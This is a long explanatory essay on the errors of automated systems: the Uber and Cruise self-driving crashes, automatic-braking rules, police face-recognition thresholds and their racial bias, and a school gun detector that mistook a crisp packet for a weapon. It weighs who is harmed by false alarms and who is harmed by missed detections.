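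When the second was over, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Like any cost matrix with a single entry for "hits a person", this design treats a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 20, although the speed of impact strongly affects whether the person survives.

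The delay was not the only obstacle to braking. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking immediately at the maximum force Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. With that limit the impact would still have been at about 35 mph. (These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.)

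After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the braking force build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. By the same arithmetic, those changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Predicting Herzberg's path correctly would have helped far more. In Uber's simulation of the crash with later software, the car recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead, started braking in time and didn't hit her.

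The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

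### Relying on the operator

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, but the car did not warn her when it began to delay braking. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, by the NTSB's estimate, and could probably have avoided Herzberg or at least slowed down.

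Uber had weakened this safeguard. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation very poorly, and do worse as failures become rarer. A company that uses a human reviewer's error rate in its calculations should therefore expect that rate to rise as the software improves.

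The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency contributed to the crash. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

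The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous. It did not find that Uber put a comfortable ride ahead of a stranger's life. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, so there were no customers to upset. Its worry about extreme manoeuvres could have been about safety, since a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the driver behind.

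The evidence does support a narrower criticism, that Uber took direct steps to prevent false alarms but relied on an operator it barely supervised to catch misses. When Uber later removed the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph. But Uber could have tested at lower speeds before the crash too.

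### The Cruise crash

Just before 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in front of oncoming traffic. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and later fled. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 mph, and one of its wheels ran over her. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her.

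Cruise (2024) commissioned and published an investigation of the crash, with a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. The review attributes the dragging to the software misjudging the location of the impact. The woman was so low and so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, beside the car, so the software registered a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop and kept the car in place. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software treat the spot as an unacceptable place to stop.

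Cruise had built some caution about people into its software, which after a collision treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a person. The review therefore concluded that the car's unsteady labelling of the woman before the impact had played no part in its decision to move. The software would have made the same decision if it had recognised her perfectly but still placed her at the car's side. Weighting mistakes in labelling people more heavily does not protect against an error about where a person is.

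It is less clear whether the car should have avoided hitting her. To do so, it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started 0.25 seconds before impact. Cruise's technical review concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that the laws of physics allowed the car to stop, but that is true only if the software needed no time to react. His stronger point is that the car had earlier warnings. It sped up by about 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. It then recorded the Nissan hitting her a few feet away and kept going at the same speed, before accelerating slightly.

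### What the pull-over was for

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator after the crash, says the software behind the manoeuvre was designed "to minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible after a collision". A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained about robotaxis that congested streets and got in the way of emergency crews. The robotaxi had no passengers whose comfort was at stake, so the manoeuvre was at least partly for the benefit of third parties, though fewer blocked streets would also have helped Cruise's relations with the city.

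The design did not account for the possibility that moving could do far more harm than staying still. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff to move after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably just hit. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them later recalled seeing the woman land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

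A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that driving with a person under the car is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for five more seconds. The car should wait if the chance that someone is underneath is greater than about 1 in 10,000. After any impact with something other than a vehicle, the chance is surely much higher. A stationary car also has time to check, unlike a car approaching a pedestrian at speed.

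The car eventually stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against the woman's body. The software classified the slipping as a mechanical fault and never identified her, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout.

Cruise's first account left out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Cruise's investigation. In those meetings, staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, but poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. Senior managers were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. The investigation found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the meetings. Regulators who depend on a company's own account of a crash can easily underestimate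 the harm to people outside the car.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the new version. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was also looking into public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

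### Braking for nothing

Needless braking can also hurt people. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed a needless stop. A self-driving car may also surprise the driver behind by braking correctly but earlier than a human would. The figures still suggest that Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms.

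Cruise had the same problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after other drivers ran into the back of Cruise cars that braked hard. In August 2024 Cruise recalled about 1,200 cars to reduce unexpected braking.

Drivers of ordinary cars also complain about needless braking. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners reported sudden braking, often on motorways. It knew of no crashes or injuries at the time. The same month it opened an investigation into 1.7 million Hondas, based on 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake for nothing, because most owners never report it. But they suggest that a needless stop usually causes a fright and only occasionally an injury, which fits a cost ratio well above 1. They don't support the occupants-and-pedestrian row of the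 earlier braking table, which treated a needless stop as almost harmless.

### The American braking rule

In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard that will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. They will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, in daylight and in darkness. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had asked for the darkness requirement because its tests showed that existing systems performed poorly at night (Carrier Management, 2024).

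The standard includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if the automatic system adds 0.25 g or more of braking, about a quarter of a car's maximum on a dry road. These tests catch systems that brake for common harmless objects, but they don't measure how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. A car that did so once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass, even though it would surprise its driver about once a year.

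Even that rate could matter. Suppose the standard added one needless hard stop a year for each of 280 million vehicles. If more than about one in 12,000 of those stops injured someone, the rule would cause more injuries than the 24,000 it is meant to prevent. Nobody seems to have published how many extra stops there would be or what share would cause injuries. Manufacturers hold much of the data needed to estimate both.

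The main industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that the standard would make cars brake far earlier than other drivers expect and cause rear-end crashes. NHTSA rejected most of the group's objections in November 2024. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records small changes, such as a correction to the test with a partly hidden pedestrian. The group's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", and in January 2025 the group asked a federal court to review it. Harris and colleagues report that the case has been on hold since February 2025.

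In late November 2026 NHTSA moved to delay the deadline for most manufacturers to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes this as a proposal, but the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had improved less than expected and that more time would make it reliable and trusted. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) condemns the delay. The group points out that the same government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

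Morrison's reason would be more convincing with figures for false alarms. Drivers may switch off a system that brakes too often for nothing, and then it protects nobody. But if the problem is that systems still miss pedestrians in the dark, the delay leaves those pedestrians at risk for two more years.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Age makes the clearest measured difference. The final version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the comparison of eight detectors mentioned earlier, found that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The researchers had labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians.

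The evidence of a skin-tone gap has weakened. In 2023 the first version of the same paper attracted attention by reporting that detectors were 7.5 percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. The final version found no significant overall difference, but it had skin-tone labels for only 3,513 people, so it could have missed a small gap.

Clothing can matter more than either, depending on the car. In the Insurance Institute's night-time tests with reflective clothing, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. The tests covered only three models, so they show how widely cars can differ but not how a typical car performs.

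*Bias Behind the Wheel* tested research detectors on single photographs. Self-driving cars combine many images with radar and usually lidar, which don't depend on street lighting. In Tempe, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before. Cars with several kinds of sensor may therefore have smaller gaps in miss rates between groups than these tests suggest. Manufacturers could settle the question by publishing their cars' on-road miss rates for children and adults.

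### Robotaxis since Cruise

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a much better record than Uber or Cruise had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a study by Waymo researchers, found that the company's cars were in 92% fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel and reported the same reduction for pedestrians.

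Waymo wrote the comparison itself, and its result depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. But insurance claims show a similar result. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two injury claims for which Waymo was liable over 25 million miles. It would have expected about 26 for human drivers over the same distance. Liability claims are a useful check because most come from people outside the insured car.

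Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause about 1.6 deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles, including about 0.3 pedestrian deaths. A low injury rate is good evidence that Waymo's cars see most people and react to them, but it can't yet show how they compare in the worst crashes.

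An average can also hide a fault that affects only certain situations. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses that autumn, including five after the company updated its software. In one case a pupil was still in the road. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December, and the NTSB began an investigation in January 2026.

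School bus laws leave an automated car little room to balance delay against risk. Drivers must wait until the bus withdraws its stop signal, even if they see no children, because a child may step out from behind the bus. Most of that waiting turns out to be unnecessary. But a car that moves off once it no longer detects anyone replaces the legal rule with its own estimate of the risk, and children suffer nearly all the harm if that estimate is wrong.

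On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The child had minor injuries. Waymo estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

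## Who bears the errors of police face recognition?

When police face-recognition software picks out the wrong person, that person can spend days in a cell, whereas a car that brakes for nobody usually delays its passengers by a few seconds. A missed match also does harm, because the police lose a lead and a victim may never see the offender caught. In 2024, British police raised the threshold of their national system to reduce false matches, then reversed the decision the next month because they were getting too few leads.

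### How a search works

Police start with a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone. Software compares the face with every photograph in a database, scores each one for similarity, and lists those with the highest scores. The operator can limit the length of this list and set a threshold, the minimum score for appearing on it. Without a threshold, the software lists somebody even if the person in the picture isn't in the database.

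UK police forces search the Police National Database (PND), which holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator reviews the candidate matches and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence.

A false match harms someone in the database, while the person in the picture being searched is unharmed and may even benefit. Everyone at risk has therefore been in custody before, though not necessarily convicted, and someone arrested by mistake can be added to the database and falsely matched later.

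### Testing the national system

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the PND's software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

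In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. These searches measure recall. In another 3,914 it did not, so any candidate was a false positive. With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the software made these errors per 1,000 searches of each kind:

| Threshold | Right person missed (volunteer in database) | Wrong person listed (volunteer not in database) |
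|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Similarity scores are not probabilities, so the relative weight a force implicitly gives to missed matches and false positives has to be inferred from these counts. Suppose half of all searches are for someone in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.8 then adds about 1.6 searches with a false positive for every extra correct match. Going from 0.8 to 0.75 adds about 21, and from 0.75 to 0.7 about 65. A force that chooses 0.7 acts as if losing a correct lead were at least 65 times as bad as listing the wrong person. If only one search in ten is for someone in the database, that ratio is nine times as high.

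The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Group | Recall at 0.9 | Recall at 0.8 | False positives at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

For men and women combined, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

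The 9.9% for Black women is the most widely reported of these figures. It comes from 60 volunteers, and the margin of error puts it between about 5% and 15%, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. Press reports have also said that the software produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is much less reliable, because 0.1% of the roughly 800 searches for white women is about one false positive. At a threshold of 0.75, where there were more errors to count, the rate was 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, a twelvefold gap.

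None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often a search of the PND returns the wrong person. The volunteers' faces were large and in focus, whereas a frame from a security camera may be dark and blurred. The PND also holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, so a face is much more likely to resemble a stranger's.

The mix of people in the database also affects false positive rates, since most false positives come from the same group as the person in the picture. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, white men make up about 69% of the six groups and Black women about 1%. If the PND has the same proportions, it holds around six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database, but more than 400 times as many of white men. False positives would then be more common than in the test for every group, with the largest increase for white men.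 The relative gap in the real system could therefore be narrower than the test suggests, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of that gap.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. The documents show that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained.

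According to the council's papers, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The papers also record "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and a complaint from forces that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

Pete Fussey, who reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told the reporters that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. But the forces may have been thinking of more than their own convenience. If the higher threshold really made searches miss rapists and burglars, the victims and future victims of those offenders would have suffered much of the harm. The papers, as reported, give no figure for how many offenders were missed.

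The Home Office defends the system by saying that a match is intelligence, not evidence. It says that officers always seek other evidence before acting, and that no one makes a decision solely because of the software. This defense relies on human checks to catch the software's mistakes, and the laboratory's test did not cover those checks. After the findings, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked for an independent inspection.

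The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold forces were using, but the Home Office says that recall was over 99% at "the operational setting". In the laboratory's results, recall is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the setting was probably 0.8 or lower. False positives differ clearly between groups at those thresholds.

People outside the police had little chance to object to the reversal, which came more than a year before the Home Office published the test. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner. Two of the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, speaking for their association, the APCC, said it seemed clear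 that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

This looks like own-standpoint scoring built into how complaints reach the people in charge. An officer who gets an empty list notices and can complain to headquarters, but someone whose photograph appears on a list by mistake usually never finds out.

### Why leads are a poor measure

The fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that return a list of possible matches, not the share that identify an offender, so it doesn't show that the system lost three-quarters of its value. If the police removed the threshold, nearly 100% of searches would return a possible match, but almost all the extra candidates could be wrong.

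Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches, and 560 return candidates at the lower threshold but only 140 do at the higher one. The higher threshold then removes the candidates from 420 searches. Suppose it also removes only 7% of the correct matches, as happened in the laboratory's test between 0.8 and 0.9. Even if all 140 remaining lists include the right person, the lower threshold would have found only about 151 correct matches. In that case, the force loses about 11 correct leads and avoids about 409 lists of innocent people.

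It is also possible that many of the 420 lost lists included the offender, because security camera pictures can be so poor that correct matches score no higher than wrong ones. The published percentages are consistent with both accounts.

Figures from Scotland suggest that most lists are not useful. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 57 positive matches or leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the PND in 2023–24, or 1.5%. If the 56% figure also applied to Police Scotland, only about one list in 37 was useful. The comparison is rough because forces submit different kinds of pictures and officers may not record every search that helped. But the gap between 56% and 1.5% is too large for the number of lists to be a sensible measure of success.

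To measure the loss directly, the police could take cases already solved with fingerprints or DNA, run the original pictures through the software at both thresholds, and count how many offenders dropped off the list. They could also test shorter lists. In the laboratory's test, the right person came first or second in all but one of the 3,513 searches, so a list of two would have kept nearly all the recall. The testers assumed lists of up to 200, though real ones may be shorter. With worse pictures the right person may rank lower, and rerunning solved cases would show how much lower.

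### One threshold for everyone

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found people from all six groups almost equally often, but its false positives fell mainly on Black women, Asian men and Asian women. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but recall was 99% for Asian men and 83% for Black men. Raising the threshold moved the inequality from false positives to misses. That is probably better for the people in the database, since the police do not wrong anyone by failing to recognise them, but it is worse for the victims of the offenders whom the software misses.

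The same score is also weaker evidence against some people than against others. If one search in ten is for someone in the database, the test results at 0.8 imply that a candidate list returned for a Black woman includes the right person about 53% of the time, compared with about 99% for a white woman. An officer who follows up both lists in the same way is unknowingly applying a looser standard of proof to Black women.

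Separate thresholds could correct much of this. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women gives a false-positive rate of 1.2% and recall of 98.0%, and a threshold of 0.75 for white men gives 1.6% and 99.3%. But someone would have to judge the race and sex of an unknown person from a poor photograph, and the police would be openly applying different rules to different races, which equality law might forbid. The right thresholds would also depend on who is in the database. Using the higher threshold for everyone avoids these problems, but in the test it lowers recall by about 2 points compared with 0.75.

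Even if error rates per search were equal, people in groups the police search for more often would face a higher risk of a false match. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales but nearly 10% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. If searches follow the same pattern as arrests, Black people's share of false matches would also be more than twice their share of the population. The laboratory tried several mixes of searches and concluded that who the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

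A better algorithm makes it much easier to choose a threshold. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says that the Home Office's replacement algorithm, from Idemia, had 100% recall and no false positives for any group in the laboratory's test, at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on the algorithm's own scale. If the scores of correct and incorrect matches never overlap, a single threshold between them is fair to every group.

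Those results are excellent but can't prove that the problem has gone. If the test included about 60 Black women, as the Cognitec one did, and produced no false positives among them, the rate for Black women generally could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. Scores may also overlap again with a larger database or worse pictures.

Part of the bias may have come from old software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the PND was running a version from 2020 that Cognitec had since updated several times. The Home Office also had an early warning in 2022, when its own tests found more false positives for women than for men, as Wilding and Boffey report.

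The Home Office said in 2025 that it expected the replacement to come into use in 2026. It is unclear whether police forces have switched to it.

### What officers did with the matches

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, says that police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than both the 14% under the stricter threshold of 2024 and the earlier 56%, although the new figure may include other databases.

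The inspectors found that some officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" and did too few other checks. Police did not always record their searches, and forces were holding custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, that officers always look for other evidence, because the inspectors found that some did not. The police chiefs' papers say that no force had reported a wrongful arrest after a PND search by November 2025, but the findings make this less reassuring, because a force that doesn't record a search may never connect it with a mistaken arrest. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that, in the data-protection regulator's audits, forces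 complied less well with the rules when searching stored pictures than when using live cameras.

The government plans to change the law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises specific legal powers and duties for police who use face recognition, and a new independent body that can enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how national technical standards will emerge and who will decide whether a technology works well enough. The new body should set and publish standards such as the face-match threshold. Keeping the threshold secret has little obvious benefit, because suspects can't see their own scores.

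### Arrests in New York and Jacksonville

In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using face recognition to investigate a man who had exposed himself in Manhattan. Williams told CBS that the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he himself is 6 feet 2. Police held him for two days, and prosecutors charged him with indecent exposure. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, says they pressed on even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was later dismissed. Williams told reporters that he still thinks about what would have happened if he had been forced to register as a sex offender.

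The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the case and says Legal Aid has seen seven such wrongful arrests in five years. Seven is a minimum because it includes only the cases that reached one organisation.

The city's police inspector general included Legal Aid's account of the case in a report published on 17 November 2026. The inspector general found that the department largely complies with the city's law on surveillance technology but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports about 26,000 searches, of which some 8,700, a third, went ahead without a supervisor's check.

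Police in Jacksonville, Florida, have also made wrongful arrests after face matches. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers for treating a possible match from the software as probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest, instead of investigating independently.

### Would a higher threshold have prevented these arrests?

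The published accounts do not give Williams's score, so it is impossible to say whether a higher threshold would have saved him. Some strangers look so alike that no usable threshold would separate them. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person typically do. A larger database is more likely to contain someone who looks almost identical to the offender.

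Comparing heights would probably have cleared Williams at once. Suppose the software's top candidate has a 30% chance of being the offender, and the recorded height fits 95% of correct candidates and a third of wrong ones. If the height fits, the chance rises to about 55%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 3%. An eight-inch difference should count for even more, since witnesses rarely misjudge height by that much. Checking where Williams was at the time would have settled the matter.

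However, the evidence must be independent of the face. A supervisor who looks at the same two photographs can catch a careless match but may be fooled by the same resemblance. A witness's choice of the candidate from a set of photographs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose that person for looking like the offender. Height, location, phone records and fingerprints don't have this weakness. Requiring such evidence before anyone is arrested on a face match would address the mistake McConvey describes in Jacksonville, whatever the threshold.

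Such a rule does less for people whom the police stop or question. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that London police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, after live cameras had wrongly identified him. They did not arrest him. Nobody knows how many people UK police have questioned because of a false match in the PND. Sometimes officers can get independent evidence only by going to the candidate's home, so checking a false match means disturbing an innocent person. A higher threshold, a shorter list or a better algorithm would spare more of those people, because the police would never see their names.

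## What happens when a detector's alarm can send the police?

The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on who hears about it and what they do next. When police search for a face, they are already investigating a crime, but a gun detector in a school raises an alarm before any investigation has begun, and armed officers can be on their way before anyone has spoken to the person it picked out. Online services face a similar problem when their software finds signs of violence or child abuse in people's messages and photographs.

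### The Kenwood alert

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that looks for firearms in pictures from ordinary security cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools, a district in Maryland, began using it in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024.

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 pm the software flagged something in his hand as a gun. Omnilert's human reviewers also thought it was a gun. A company spokesman told The Banner, a local news outlet, that the reviewers forwarded the image to the district within seconds.

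Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of what followed. Two of the district's safety managers and a school-safety official from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

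Allen said police pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. The officers found only the crisp packet. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he told a local television station, according to a CNN report reposted by the AI Incident Database as *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025).

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner, Smith opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspectors found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message announcing a cancellation. Smith told them she noticed it only after she had tried to reach safety staff and the police had told her the grounds were clear.

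Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only the district's safety office was supposed to decide whether to call the police, and the district said the others received alerts "for awareness purposes". But anyone who believes a pupil has a gun is likely to call for help, whatever the purpose of the alert. The district said it had trained its principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records. The inspectors also found that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

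The inspectors recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school leaders and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

The report says the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with something sticking out slightly beyond his fingers, and not just to the crisp packet. It also says the system showed no bias, because it detects objects and doesn't use race or sex. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doesn't accept this.

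The inspectors' reason is weaker than it sounds, because a detector that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if a dark object is harder to see against dark skin in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups, and neither The Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be answered by testing the software.

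### What the lawsuit alleges

On 17 November 2026 Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says in its press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. The complaint says that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that police handcuffed and searched all four teenagers although the alert concerned only one.

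*School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports the complaint's allegations that one officer said, "It's the Omnilert", and that another thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". If he did say that, he recognised that the stop could have ended much worse if even one frightened boy had run. No court has ruled on these claims.

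The 90% figure, if correct, suggests that the software's scores were badly calibrated. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required telling the police. If many of those alerts had scores near 90%, anyone who read the scores as probabilities would have been far too alarmed. The distribution of Omnilert's scores does not appear to be public.

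The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, the inspector general did not find that. Some alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, even though nobody needed to call the police.

### "The process functioned as intended"

Omnilert expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended", because the system is meant to find possible threats and pass them to people to check. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Police said their officers responded proportionately to the information they had. The district still stood by the system after the lawsuit, TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026)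 reports.

This defence is partly right. A detector that must not miss guns will flag many harmless objects, and the district's reviewers rejected this alert within two minutes. But the process did not work as intended, because officers still pointed guns at a boy over an alert those reviewers had cancelled. Omnilert's own reviewers had also let the image through. The company's spokesman said it still looked like a gun to most people who knew it wasn't one, while Allen, whom police showed the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips.

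Less than three weeks later, police searched another school in the county, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert. Staff moved students to a supervised area, and officers found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. It is unclear whether the district's reviewers had approved that alert.

### Why a sensitive alarm needs a reliable filter

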